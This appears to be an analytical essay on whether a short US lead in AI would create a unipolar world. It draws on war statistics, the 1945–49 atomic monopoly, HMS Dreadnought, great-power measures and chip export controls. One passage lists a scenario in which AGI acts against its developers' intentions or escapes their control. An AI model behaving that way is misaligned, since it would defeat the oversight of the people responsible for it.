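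Monteiro describes 18.2% as the probability that a war involving a great power would break out "in any given year", but for the multipolar and bipolar periods he divides by great-power years. He also seems to count each war once, however many great powers fought in it. The First World War, which all eight great powers entered, adds only one to his count of 33. Counting each power's entry into a war separately would raise the multipolar rate and leave the unipolar rate unchanged.

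Counting entries into war and dividing by great-power years measures how often a typical great power goes to war, while dividing by calendar years measures how often wars involving a great power occur. The second measure seems closer to what people mean when they ask which world is safer, and on it unipolarity falls between the other two systems.

The 59% figure also depends on counting similar wars inconsistently. Monteiro counts the United States as at war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2011 and in Iraq from 2003 to 2010. Wohlforth points out that both soon turned into civil wars in which the United States helped recognised governments fight insurgents. The Soviet Union did much the same in Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989, but Monteiro leaves those years out. His 14 bipolar years at war equal the total for Korea (1950–53), Hungary (1956) and Vietnam (1965–73).

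There are two ways to make the count consistent. Adding the eleven calendar years of the Soviet war in Afghanistan raises the bipolar figure from 16% to 28%, which is still only half the unipolar figure. Counting only the years in which American forces were fighting another government (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003) lowers the unipolar figure to 4 years out of 22, or 18%, the same as under multipolarity. If long occupations count against the United States, the colonial campaigns that Britain and France fought through much of the nineteenth century should count against them too, but a list of wars between states leaves out most of those campaigns.

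So Monteiro's headline number exaggerates how unusual the period was, but he is right that those years provide no evidence that the leading power was peaceful. Four wars in 22 years is a lot for one country, and many scholars would have expected a democracy to fight less in a world with more democracies than ever before.

### The United States before and after 1990

Comparing the United States during and after the Cold War avoids some of these difficulties, because its constitution and most of its alliances stayed the same while its main rival disappeared. By Monteiro's count, it was at war for 13 years in each period. That is 30% of the years under bipolarity and 59% under unipolarity, because the Cold War lasted twice as long.

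The best test of this kind is by Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*. They compared American interventions abroad in 1945–90 with those after 1990, using a dataset that covers 1776 to 2019 and includes threats and displays of force as well as fighting. After controlling for earlier interventions and other factors that theorists consider important, they found that interventions became significantly more frequent after 1990. They conclude that unipolarity may draw the leading state into more military disputes, though not necessarily the system as a whole.

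This supports Monteiro's prediction about the leader better than his own table does, but it doesn't show that the loss of a Soviet counterweight was the reason. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the spread of precision-guided weapons also made interventions more likely, and both came after 1990. Interventions also vary in size. About 95,000 Americans died in the Korean and Vietnam wars, compared with roughly 7,000 in Iraq and Afghanistan. Local people suffered far more than Americans in all four wars, and Korea and Vietnam were the deadliest for them too.

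If Monteiro's figures for the unipolar period are extended to August 2021, when American troops left Afghanistan, the share of years the United States spent at war rises, because its wars took longer to finish, but the rate of new wars falls. The country was at war in 23 of the 32 years from 1990 to 2021, or 72%. The rate of new wars falls from 0.18 a year to about 0.13, or 0.16 if one adds NATO's 2011 air campaign in Libya, which is not on Monteiro's list.

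The years after 1990 were very different for other countries. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish project that tracks organised violence worldwide, recorded no armed conflict between states from 2004 to 2007. Monteiro counts the United States, the world's only great power, as at war in all four of those years. Wohlforth relied on figures like these when he described unipolarity as the most peaceful system ever.

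That was a fair reading in 2012, but it is now badly out of date. The Uppsala researchers counted more than 200,000 deaths from organised violence in 2022, the highest total since the Rwandan genocide of 1994, mainly because of the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine. In 2024 they counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state, the most in any year since their records began in 1946. As a share of the world's population, though, the death toll in 2022 was still far lower than in the worst years of the Korean War.

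Whether these deaths count against unipolarity depends on when it ended. Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the world was still unipolar, and on that view the war in Ukraine counts as a war under unipolarity. Someone who thinks unipolarity ended around 2015 can count the peaceful years as unipolar and exclude the violent ones. For the comparison to be fair, the end date should be chosen without looking at the casualties first.

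### One case of each

The modern record contains one bipolar period and one unipolar period, and the difference between them in Monteiro's table might be luck. Seven wars involved a great power in the 66 years from 1946 to 2011, four of them in the last third, when the system was unipolar. By a rough calculation, if the true rate of war had been constant, chance alone would put at least four of the seven in that third about 17% of the time.

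The difference in war rates between bipolarity and multipolarity is harder to explain by chance. If the rate had stayed the same as before 1945, there would have been only about a 1% chance of three or fewer wars in 44 years. But every bipolar or unipolar year in the data since 1816 also falls in the nuclear age, so the statistics can't show whether the difference is due to polarity or nuclear weapons.

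Both percentages depend on the assumption that wars are independent of one another, and they aren't. Levy found that a war was more likely to begin while another was under way, but not once the first had ended. The American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq both followed from the attacks of 2001. If we count them as one case, the unipolar sample is even smaller.

The same difficulty affects the question of whether war has declined. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who analysed the Correlates of War data, wrote that the debate is hard to resolve because "war is an inherently rare event", as Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* reports. He calculated that the relative calm since 1945, which has lasted nearly eighty years, would have to continue for at least another century to be a statistically significant trend. The twenty or thirty years of American predominance are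 an even shorter record, so they can't establish much about unipolarity.

Researchers also disagree about which years belong to which system. According to the Stimson Center, one study classifies 1919 as unipolar, another as balanced multipolarity and a third as unbalanced multipolarity. Marco Nilsson, in *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited*, used five measures of polarity to study how long wars lasted. Wayman defined a unipolar system as one in which no states are hostile enough to fear each other, which would make unipolarity peaceful by definition and exclude the world since 1990.

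Some measures of polarity hardly concern power at all. *Kantian Fractionalization Predicts the Conflict Propensity of the International System* (Cranmer, Menninga and Mucha, 2014) includes one that divides Wayman's ratio for alliances by its lowest possible value. In 1950 five great powers were in two camps, so the ratio was 2/5, or 0.4. That is the minimum, so the score is 1, meaning perfect bipolarity. Wayman's own figures show the major powers at their most polarised just before the First World War, the worst war the world had seen until then, and during the Cold War, which ended in the peaceful collapse of one side.

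The present system is no easier to classify. In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, Motin (2024) counts China, Russia and the United States as great powers and argues that systems with three great powers are the most warlike. He bases that argument on three ancient cases, one from the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and two from China. He leaves unipolar systems out of the comparison because, by definition, a system with only one great power can't have a great-power war.

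The same definition makes any record of unipolarity look more peaceful than it should. If the United States and China fought over Taiwan, many scholars would conclude from China's ability to sustain the war that it had already become a great power, and would count the war under bipolarity. They would do so even if the war began because the United States was trying to remain the only great power, or because China was trying to prevent that.

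## What happened when one state alone had the atomic bomb?

War statistics compare periods with different numbers of great powers, but Amodei's prediction concerns one technology that one side has and the other lacks. The closest precedent is the four years from July 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Its rival, the Soviet Union, was a large authoritarian state determined to catch up, and American leaders knew it eventually would. They gained much less from the monopoly than many of them had hoped.

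### A small and clumsy arsenal

The arsenal was tiny at first. Paul Avey (2019), in *Tempting Fate*, a study of how states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them, gives these figures:

| Year | American warheads | Combined yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The entire US nuclear arsenal in 1947 had less than 2% of the explosive power of the largest hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1954.

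The bombs were also hard to deliver. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and those aircraft needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In late 1948 General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for atomic bombing, and ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit its target, and half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet away, too far for a bomb of Hiroshima's size to be effective.

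American planners did not expect such a force to win a war by itself. A 1949 report to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but might make the population more willing to fight (Gentile, 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). The war plan of December 1949 therefore resembled the Second World War, according to David Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. The Western allies would lose most of Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back.

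The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Holloway notes that this was twenty months later than its government had planned, but several years sooner than the CIA had thought likely. The test ended the American monopoly, but the United States remained superior. In mid-1950 it had nearly 300 bombs, while the Soviet Union had a handful. The United States had about 2,400 to the Soviet Union's 200 in 1955, and more than 18,000 to about 1,600 in 1960.

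This numerical lead became less useful as the Soviet arsenal grew, because even a few hydrogen bombs could destroy a country's largest cities. The hydrogen bomb itself restored the American monopoly only briefly. The United States tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own three years later. This is a discouraging precedent for Anthropic's hope of renewing the American lead with each generation of AI models.

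### What did the monopoly achieve?

American officials hoped that the bomb would give them more bargaining power over Eastern Europe, as E-International Relations' *Strategic or Symbolic?* recounts, but it didn't. When the wartime allies' foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, the Soviet minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, was more stubborn than the Americans had expected. Holloway explains that Stalin was afraid of looking weak, since one concession might invite demands for more. By the spring of 1948, communists loyal to Moscow governed Poland, Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. Truman made no explicit nuclear threat to prevent this, and he probably couldn't have made a believable one, since few people would have expected him to destroy Moscow over who governed Poland.

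Stalin was more careful outside the area his army occupied. He gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946, stopped pressing Turkey for control of its straits, and gave the Greek communists little help. The bomb may have contributed to this caution, but so did the state of his country, which had just lost more than 20 million people. Truman later claimed to have forced the withdrawal from Iran, but historians have found no record of a nuclear threat.

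The most ambitious attempt to negotiate from strength was the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations for the United States in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would control the world's uranium and every plant that could make material for bombs, and would have the right to inspect any country. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out the controls.

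Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own programme while the United States still had bombs and might find a reason to keep them. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, calls the offer generous but argues that it could never have convinced Moscow. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have traded its advantage for a promise it couldn't check. A United Nations commission approved the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

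Amodei, too, hopes that the United States will use a lead to negotiate rules. The Baruch Plan suggests that a lead gives the weaker side a reason to negotiate, but also a reason to suspect that any agreement will make its weakness permanent. Stalin might have refused foreign inspectors on any terms, so this case is limited evidence. Still, the two countries first agreed to limit their nuclear forces in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

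The monopoly also failed to prevent the most direct Soviet challenge of the period. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the road, rail and river routes from western Germany to Berlin, hoping to stop the creation of a West German state. But Avey shows that the blockade was limited. Soviet officers kept helping Western officials manage the air routes into the city and did not jam the radars the airlift needed. Food and coal still reached West Berlin from the Soviet zone. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, having failed to stop the West German state.

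Avey attributes some of this restraint to the bomb. Soviet leaders expected the United States to use it in any war, and Gromyko recalled that the general staff worried about an American arsenal of only ten or fifteen bombs. But Avey admits that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the bomb in their decisions about Berlin. The main American nuclear signal, Truman's dispatch of sixty B-29 bombers to Britain, was rather weak because the particular B-29s he sent couldn't carry atomic bombs, and Soviet intelligence probably knew it.

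In Holloway's view, the bomb made Stalin both more cautious about using force and less willing to compromise. It also made the Americans more confident, which helps explain why they promised to defend Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. So the monopoly may have helped stop Soviet expansion, but it did little to reverse earlier Soviet gains.

### Why this was not a unipolar world

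Monteiro classes these years as bipolar or as an unbalanced form of multipolarity because of the strength of the Soviet army, which Avey documents. In 1948 the Soviet army had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within thirty days of mobilising. In March 1949 Western governments could field about ten divisions against a Soviet attack. American intelligence rated a Soviet rifle division at only half the combat power of an American infantry division, but thought the Soviet Union could overrun continental Europe in about six months. Some analysts thought it could do so in two. Avey thinks some of the estimates exaggerated the danger, but that the West still couldn't have defended Europe with conventional forces.

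Each side could therefore do something that the other could not prevent. The United States could bomb Soviet cities, and the Soviet Union could take Western Europe, whose factories would have made it much stronger. The United States was still more powerful, because it was far richer and had a long-range bomber force and an ocean-going navy that the Soviet Union couldn't match.

The balance might have changed if the monopoly had lasted longer. The Soviet Union got its own atomic bomb in 1949, just as the American arsenal was becoming large. The United States added 120 warheads that year, more than twice as many as it had owned the year before. If it had been the only country with thousands of hydrogen bombs ten years later, the Soviet army might no longer have been enough to offset them.

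### Why the United States did not attack first

Some Americans wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, they reasoned that the democracies should have fought Hitler before he was ready, so they should deal with Stalin while he had no bomb. Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill shared this view for a time.

Gentile found similar thinking at high levels of the armed forces. In a classified memo, Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued for a preventive atomic war. In 1947 a board reviewing the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the United States revise its idea of aggression, so that it could strike an enemy before the enemy inflicted serious damage. The Joint Chiefs marked those paragraphs for Truman's attention. They told him such a change was a political decision, but didn't argue against it.

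Truman never adopted the idea of preventive war, and wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the air force removed him.

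*Historical Trends on Preemption* considers American moral aversion to starting a war the most important reason for this restraint. There were also strong practical reasons: the country had just demobilised, its planners didn't know where to find the Soviet bomb plants, and the CIA thought there was more time. Both kinds of reason appear in *NSC 68*, a government strategy paper of April 1950. It rejected a surprise attack as repugnant to many Americans, and doubted that atomic bombing alone would make the Soviet leaders surrender before their army had taken most of Eurasia.

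Debs and Monteiro (2016) argue in *Nuclear Politics* that to get the bomb, any state must be threatened enough to want it and strong enough, or have a strong enough ally, to deter its enemies from attacking while it builds one. They find that no weak state without a nuclear-armed protector has ever succeeded. The Soviet Union had no such protector, but its army was strong enough to deter the United States from a preventive war.

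If they are right, the peace of those years owed a good deal to Soviet strength rather than to American predominance. A leader with the same advantage over a weaker country might therefore show less restraint.

In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that talk of preventive war was surprisingly common in Washington in the early 1950s, after the American monopoly had ended, because American leaders expected to lose their superiority. *NSC 68* predicted that the Soviet Union would have a dangerous atomic force by 1954. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wondered in a memo whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war at the end of 1954.

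Trachtenberg also found that the United States behaved cautiously when it felt weak, as it did after China entered the Korean War in 1950, and grew bolder as its rearmament took effect. On his account, the leading power was most tempted to act when it was strong but expected to lose its advantage. A one- or two-year American lead in AI would put the United States in that position almost immediately.

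### How the monopoly shortened itself

The Soviet bomb project was small until August 1945. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme. Avey quotes Stalin telling his scientists, "The balance has been broken." The programme eventually employed several hundred thousand people in a country short of food and housing. Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb anyway, since he had started the project during the war, but the American bomb made it urgent. The effect of the monopoly is difficult to separate from the effect of seeing two cities destroyed, and a lead in AI might not produce that kind of shock.

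The United States tried to slow the Soviet Union by controlling a scarce input, much as it now does with chips. From 1944, the United States and Britain bought up uranium through a joint agency, the Combined Development Trust. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it had little good ore. But Soviet engineers found enough in Central Asia and in the parts of Germany and Czechoslovakia that their army had reached. Klaus Fuchs and other spies supplied design information, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

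Advanced chips should be easier to control than uranium. A country can't mine them, and only a few companies, mostly in states friendly to the United States, make the machines that produce them. But Groves was also confident in his estimates of the uranium supply, and he underestimated how much the Soviet Union could get.

American secrecy also pushed Britain, an ally, into building its own bomb. British scientists had worked on the wartime project, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. The British government began its own programme and tested a bomb in October 1952. It feared dependence on American decisions rather than an American attack, so this resembles the leash-slipping that Layne described. Anyone planning a unipolar AI world led by the United States and its allies would have to decide how much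 access to the technology the allies get.

### HMS *Dreadnought*

A leader's innovation can make its existing advantage count for less. When Britain completed the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906, most battleships had four large guns and piston engines. *Dreadnought* had ten large guns and steam turbines, so it was faster and could hit much harder at long range. Britain had at least twice as many older battleships as Germany, but they all now looked out of date, and Britain led by just one ship of the new type. Germany began building its own dreadnoughts in 1907, and by August 1914 it had about 13 to Britain's 20.

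Admiral John Fisher had good reasons for pushing the design through. The United States and Japan were already planning ships with similar guns, and Britain could build faster than anyone else. Britain stayed ahead of Germany, but it had to pay for a new lead, which was smaller than the old one.

Something like this happened in AI shortly before Amodei wrote his essay. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. According to Amodei, the method for training reasoning models was new, so companies could make large gains with little compute, and several could temporarily produce good models. He expected the advantage to return to the companies with the most chips as everyone spent more on the method.

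That is close to Fisher's argument about shipyards, and it may well be correct. But it depends on new methods continuing to benefit from large amounts of compute. If an American company discovered a method that needed far fewer chips, and Chinese developers learned of it, the export controls would protect much less of the lead.

### How far does the analogy hold?

Private development makes a lead in AI harder to keep than a lead in nuclear weapons. Truman's government owned every bomb and kept the size of the arsenal secret even from most of its own officials. AI companies sell access to their models, and their researchers change employers. Stalin needed spies to learn what the Americans knew, but Chinese developers can learn from American models through distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Stricter security would help, but the companies would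 still have to give customers access to their models.

A lead in AI is also harder to detect than a lead in atomic weapons. Within days of the Soviet test in 1949, an American aircraft collected radioactive traces of it, and Washington soon knew that its monopoly was over. There may be no comparable event when a country acquires AI of the kind Amodei describes. Debs and Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that peace prevails when states can see one another's military investments perfectly, because the threat of war deters investments that would shift power sharply. If a state can hide such investments, its rival may attack without firm evidence that it has made them.

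By that reasoning, uncertainty about the size of an American AI lead would make the lead less safe. It could also make the lead less useful, because Washington can't bargain with a capability that Beijing doesn't believe exists. Demonstrating the capability might convince Beijing, but it might also show Chinese developers what to copy.

Stalin refused to give way in Eastern Europe during the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb. China has hundreds of nuclear warheads, so it should be at least as hard to coerce, unless the United States could use AI to disarm it. That makes it less likely that a lead in AI would give Washington much leverage. China's warheads also give Beijing less reason to panic than Stalin had, which is a point in favour of Amodei's preferred world.

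AI's general usefulness supports Amodei's case more clearly. Truman could do little with his bombs except threaten mass killing. A government with better AI could use it for intelligence, cyberattacks, weapons design and economic growth without crossing such an obvious line. It might also gain a usable capability sooner. The United States had to make each bomb separately and had only 13 after two years, but a developer that has trained a model can run as many copies as its chips allow. The economic benefits could take much longer, since general-purpose technologies have usually spread slowly.

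Amodei's best reason to expect a different result is that AI may speed up its own development, whereas an atomic bomb didn't help design a better one. But the lead would need to grow quickly. The nuclear monopoly lasted two to four times as long as the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for, and the Soviet Union was still a great power when the monopoly ended.

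## Would a lead in AI make the United States the only great power?

A lead of only 12 to 24 months, which is what Anthropic hopes for, would probably not make the United States the only great power. A state's rank depends on its economy and armed forces, and better AI models would have to change those first. Scholars also disagree about whether the United States is still the only great power or China has already joined it.

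### Who counts as a great power now?

In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Brooks and Wohlforth reject both multipolarity and bipolarity. They find that no third state comes close to the United States and China, because Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Russia have too few people and India is too poor. They accept that China has narrowed the economic gap, so they call the present system "partial unipolarity". But they find that American firms earn 53% of worldwide profits in high-technology industries, while Chinese firms earn only 6%. They also compared the two countries' stocks of 13 kinds of equipment used to control the air, the open sea and space, such as nuclear submarines and heavy transport planes. For eight of the 13, China had less than a fifth as many as the United States.

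These measures favour a state that operates worldwide. China wouldn't need aircraft carriers in the Atlantic to fight over Taiwan, and a factory with thin profit margins can still make a lot of missiles.

In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind (2024) took the states that scholars had listed as great powers between 1820 and 1990 and calculated each one's capabilities in each decade as a percentage of the leading state's. The table compares the results with China in 2023.

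| Measure, as % of the leading state | Middle half of past great powers | Median | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, adjusted for prices | 17–45 | 27 | 130 |
| GDP multiplied by GDP per person | 8–28 | 15 | 36 |
| Military spending | 23–105 | 48 | 32 |
| Military personnel | 88–267 | 175 | 153 |

China is inside or above the normal range on every measure. Lind points out that the Soviet Union sustained the Cold War with a GDP that peaked at about 44% of America's, so a state can be a dangerous rival with a much smaller economy. She finds no third great power. Japan and Germany have the economies but not the armed forces, while India and Russia are close to the economic threshold but spend far too little on their militaries to qualify. She again counted two great powers in *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025).

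Lind's threshold is rather low, partly because her list for 1950–90 includes Britain, France, Germany and China alongside the two superpowers. If all six were great powers, the Cold War wasn't bipolar. She addresses this by putting superpowers in a higher class, separated from the rest by a large gap. Her direct comparison of China with the Soviet Union is more convincing, because nearly everyone accepts that the Soviet Union was a pole, and China exceeds it on most of her measures.

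In *The Multipolar Delusion*, Mohan (2026) sets a much stricter test. A pole must be able to project military power globally, lead in technology and industry, anchor alliances, shape norms, provide public goods and absorb shocks to the whole system. He thinks only the United States passes. China's currency has little international reach, and its forces lack the bases and allies they would need to operate far from home. But the Soviet Union might have failed this test too. Even the United States is a doubtful case, because Mohan argues that it has given up the responsibilities of leadership.

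All these scholars rank the United States first and China second. If the world is already unipolar, as Mohan believes, a lead in AI could prolong that. Lind places China in the top rank too, so by her standard the lead would have to push China out of that rank to make the United States the only great power. Her standard seems more useful for questions of war and peace, because it identifies the states that can sustain a serious contest with the leader.

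### The gap in late 2026

Amodei's essay predicted "two starkly different worlds" in 2026–27, depending on whether China obtained millions of advanced chips. By the end of 2026, the world resembled neither. American companies had the best models, but Chinese developers were only months behind, whereas Amodei had described China as either having such models or not having them. The gap hadn't clearly widened since January 2025, when he put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind. His forecast still covers 2027.

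The gap in chips is much larger. Amodei predicted that the American advantage in computing clusters would "grow greatly" with the next generation, and the projections for Huawei's output support this. Chinese companies have partly escaped the chip shortage by using data centres abroad. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. American export law doesn't prevent this, because it covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

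Smuggling also continues. Federal prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Amodei thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. The alleged scheme falls between those amounts, and the authorities eventually found it.

Chinese developers have also learned to do more with each chip. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described models that use only some of their parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, for each piece of text. Standard models compare every piece of text with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computing power and memory for long documents. DeepSeek's "sparse attention" reduces both by making only some of these comparisons, and other Chinese developers have adopted it. But Anthropic says such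 savings haven't made up for the shortage of chips.

American chip policy has been inconsistent since Amodei wrote. He wanted a ban on the H20, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market that is better at running models than at training them. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and in August agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department, whose default had been to refuse such sales, began to consider them case by case. In September 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, still treated it as an open question how, or whether, to restrict China's access to advanced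 chips (CNAS, 2026).

Washington has therefore never tried the well-enforced controls that Amodei's argument requires, so the narrow gap in models doesn't prove that they would fail. The gap does suggest that a unipolar AI world would depend on a government keeping to one policy for years, against the wishes of companies that want to sell.

The two countries' use of AI is harder to compare. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, reports in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter ChinAI, that Chinese businesses use cloud computing, which is how many companies get their AI, at half the American rate. But CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that China could gain a lot of productivity by putting AI into its leading industries, even if its models and hardware lag. Both could be right, since a country can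 have excellent car factories and many small firms that lag in technology.

### How better models become national power

Amodei compared powerful AI to a new country of ten million people, each as good as a Nobel Prize winner in every field. He told Schneider it would speed up science and the economy, and help with intelligence analysis and drone swarms. But he also said these geniuses could control things only "in a virtual way". They would still need other people's laboratories, factories and soldiers.

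The conversion of models into power is the subject of CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which it could affect the balance between the United States and China:

1. It could raise economic growth and productive capacity.
2. It could give one country more influence over the information people see worldwide.
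3. It could provide new military capabilities.
4. It could act against its developers' intentions on a large scale, or escape their control.
5. It could have political effects that follow from the other changes.

The fourth mechanism could weaken the leading country, perhaps before any other, and the fifth could too if many people lost their jobs and blamed the government. A country could therefore lead in AI without leading in power, even if the AI works as well as its developers hope.

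Stokes argues that a country has to find valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives, and that this will sometimes be unworkable. The slowest stage of a process also limits the gain. Suppose design takes half the time needed to develop and build a new missile, and testing and production take the other half. If AI makes design ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process still takes 55% as long as before.

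Military decisions have similar limits, since even an excellent plan doesn't give a navy more ships. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* distinguishes better decisions from faster ones and predicts that existing political and military conditions will restrict the benefit of both.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon is sceptical about the information mechanism. He expects AI propaganda to make people more divided and distrustful, and considers it fanciful that one government could use it to win large majorities over to its view. If he is right, AI propaganda would do more to damage rivals than to attract followers, and both sides could probably use it.

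Stokes also divides the competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it, and both have it. Amodei's unipolar AI world is the third phase and his bipolar one is the fourth. Stokes warns that the phases may blur if AGI doesn't arrive in a single observable step, and the gradual progress toward it so far supports him. He also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. China could do the same, so the third phase might be short.

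### Weeks or decades?

Ding thinks even a real lead in AI might take decades to affect national power. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he examines more than ten general-purpose technologies, which have uses throughout the economy, and finds that all of them spread slowly. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity when they simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Ding found that electricity also took decades to change armies, mostly through communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular new weapons.

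Anthropic expects AI to move much faster. It says a government could deploy a new capability in targeting, drone coordination or finding software flaws "in weeks, not years". Ding notes that Anthropic's source for this is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where developers have shortened weapons development to weeks. He thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in those weapons.

Software provides better evidence for Anthropic's view. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that finds security flaws. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An intelligence agency could presumably start looking for flaws in a rival's networks just as quickly. JPMorganChase thinks such models could widen the differences between countries "overnight", though it also expects China to develop comparable technology.

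Drone swarms are different, because somebody has to build the drones and train people to supply and repair them. So the answer probably depends on the capability. A lead of one or two years could matter a great deal in cyber operations and very little in logistics.

The main reason to doubt the historical pattern is that AI could improve itself, a possibility that a commenter on Ding's post said he had hardly considered. Unlike electricity, AI can help design better versions of the technology and advise factory owners on how to reorganize their work around it. Ding admits that AI could be different, but he points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. They had to redesign their jobs around instructing and checking the AI, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up its bad work. Ding thinks an economy or an army would need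 much longer to make such changes.

That experiment already looks dated. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so large engineering departments had adapted quickly. But these companies are about the easiest case, because they make software and find out within hours whether it works. An army seldom fights, so it may not discover for years that it has reorganised badly.

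Ding also disputes Amodei's claim that China would be better than the United States at applying AI to military uses if the two had equally good models. Besides the cloud figures, he cites his own forthcoming research, which finds that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and personnel between civilian industry and the military. If he is right, a bipolar AI world is less dangerous for the United States than Amodei fears. A unipolar AI world is also less valuable to it, because China might have equivalent models before the American economy and armed forces had absorbed the first American ones.

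### How long would the lead have to last?

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that whether a short lead matters depends on two uncertainties. The first is whether progress continues to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything, or remains limited and uneven. The second is how easily a follower can catch up through espionage, stolen models, distillation or clever training on older chips. A narrow lead could be decisive if progress continues and copying is hard. If progress is uneven and copying is easy, a country would do better to focus on using AI well.

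Faster progress makes a lead more valuable, but not necessarily longer. Suppose that Chinese developers are six months behind, and that AI then triples the speed of AI research. Six months now contain as much progress as eighteen did before, so the gap in ability is much wider. But if Chinese research speeds up equally once it has models of the same quality, Chinese developers still reach each level six months after the Americans. The delay grows only if something prevents them from speeding up as much. Anthropic thinks the shortage of chips would do this, because AI researchers need computing power to run and to test their ideas. This is plausible, and it is the best argument for expecting a lead to last, but events in the two years since Amodei's essay have not yet confirmed it.

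Lind's figures give a rough idea of how long a lead in AI would need to last to make the United States the only great power. None of her measures includes technology directly, so AI would count only when it changed output or military strength. Her combined economic measure multiplies GDP by GDP per person. If populations stay the same, doubling the American economy relative to China's would cut China's score to a quarter of its present level. To lower that score from 36% to 8%, the bottom of the normal range, the American economy would have to grow to about 2.1 times its present size relative to China's.

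If AI let the American economy gain 10% a year on China's, this would take about eight years. After two years China would still score about 25%, well above the median for past great powers. Even at 30% a year, it would take nearly three years. Measured by price-adjusted GDP alone, China would stay within or above the normal range for much longer.

Military spending could change sooner. China would fall below the normal range if the United States increased its spending by about 40% and China didn't respond. But Brooks and Wohlforth put Chinese military spending at a steady 2% of GDP, while the Soviet Union spent more than 10%. China could keep raising its spending for a long time before it reached the Soviet share of GDP.

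### Nuclear weapons

A large enough economy might make the United States much stronger than China but still unable to defeat it. Fearon argues that even a great lead in AI is unlikely to change this, because China could still destroy American cities. His example is North Korea, which has about 7% of the American population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now it can deter an invasion by itself.

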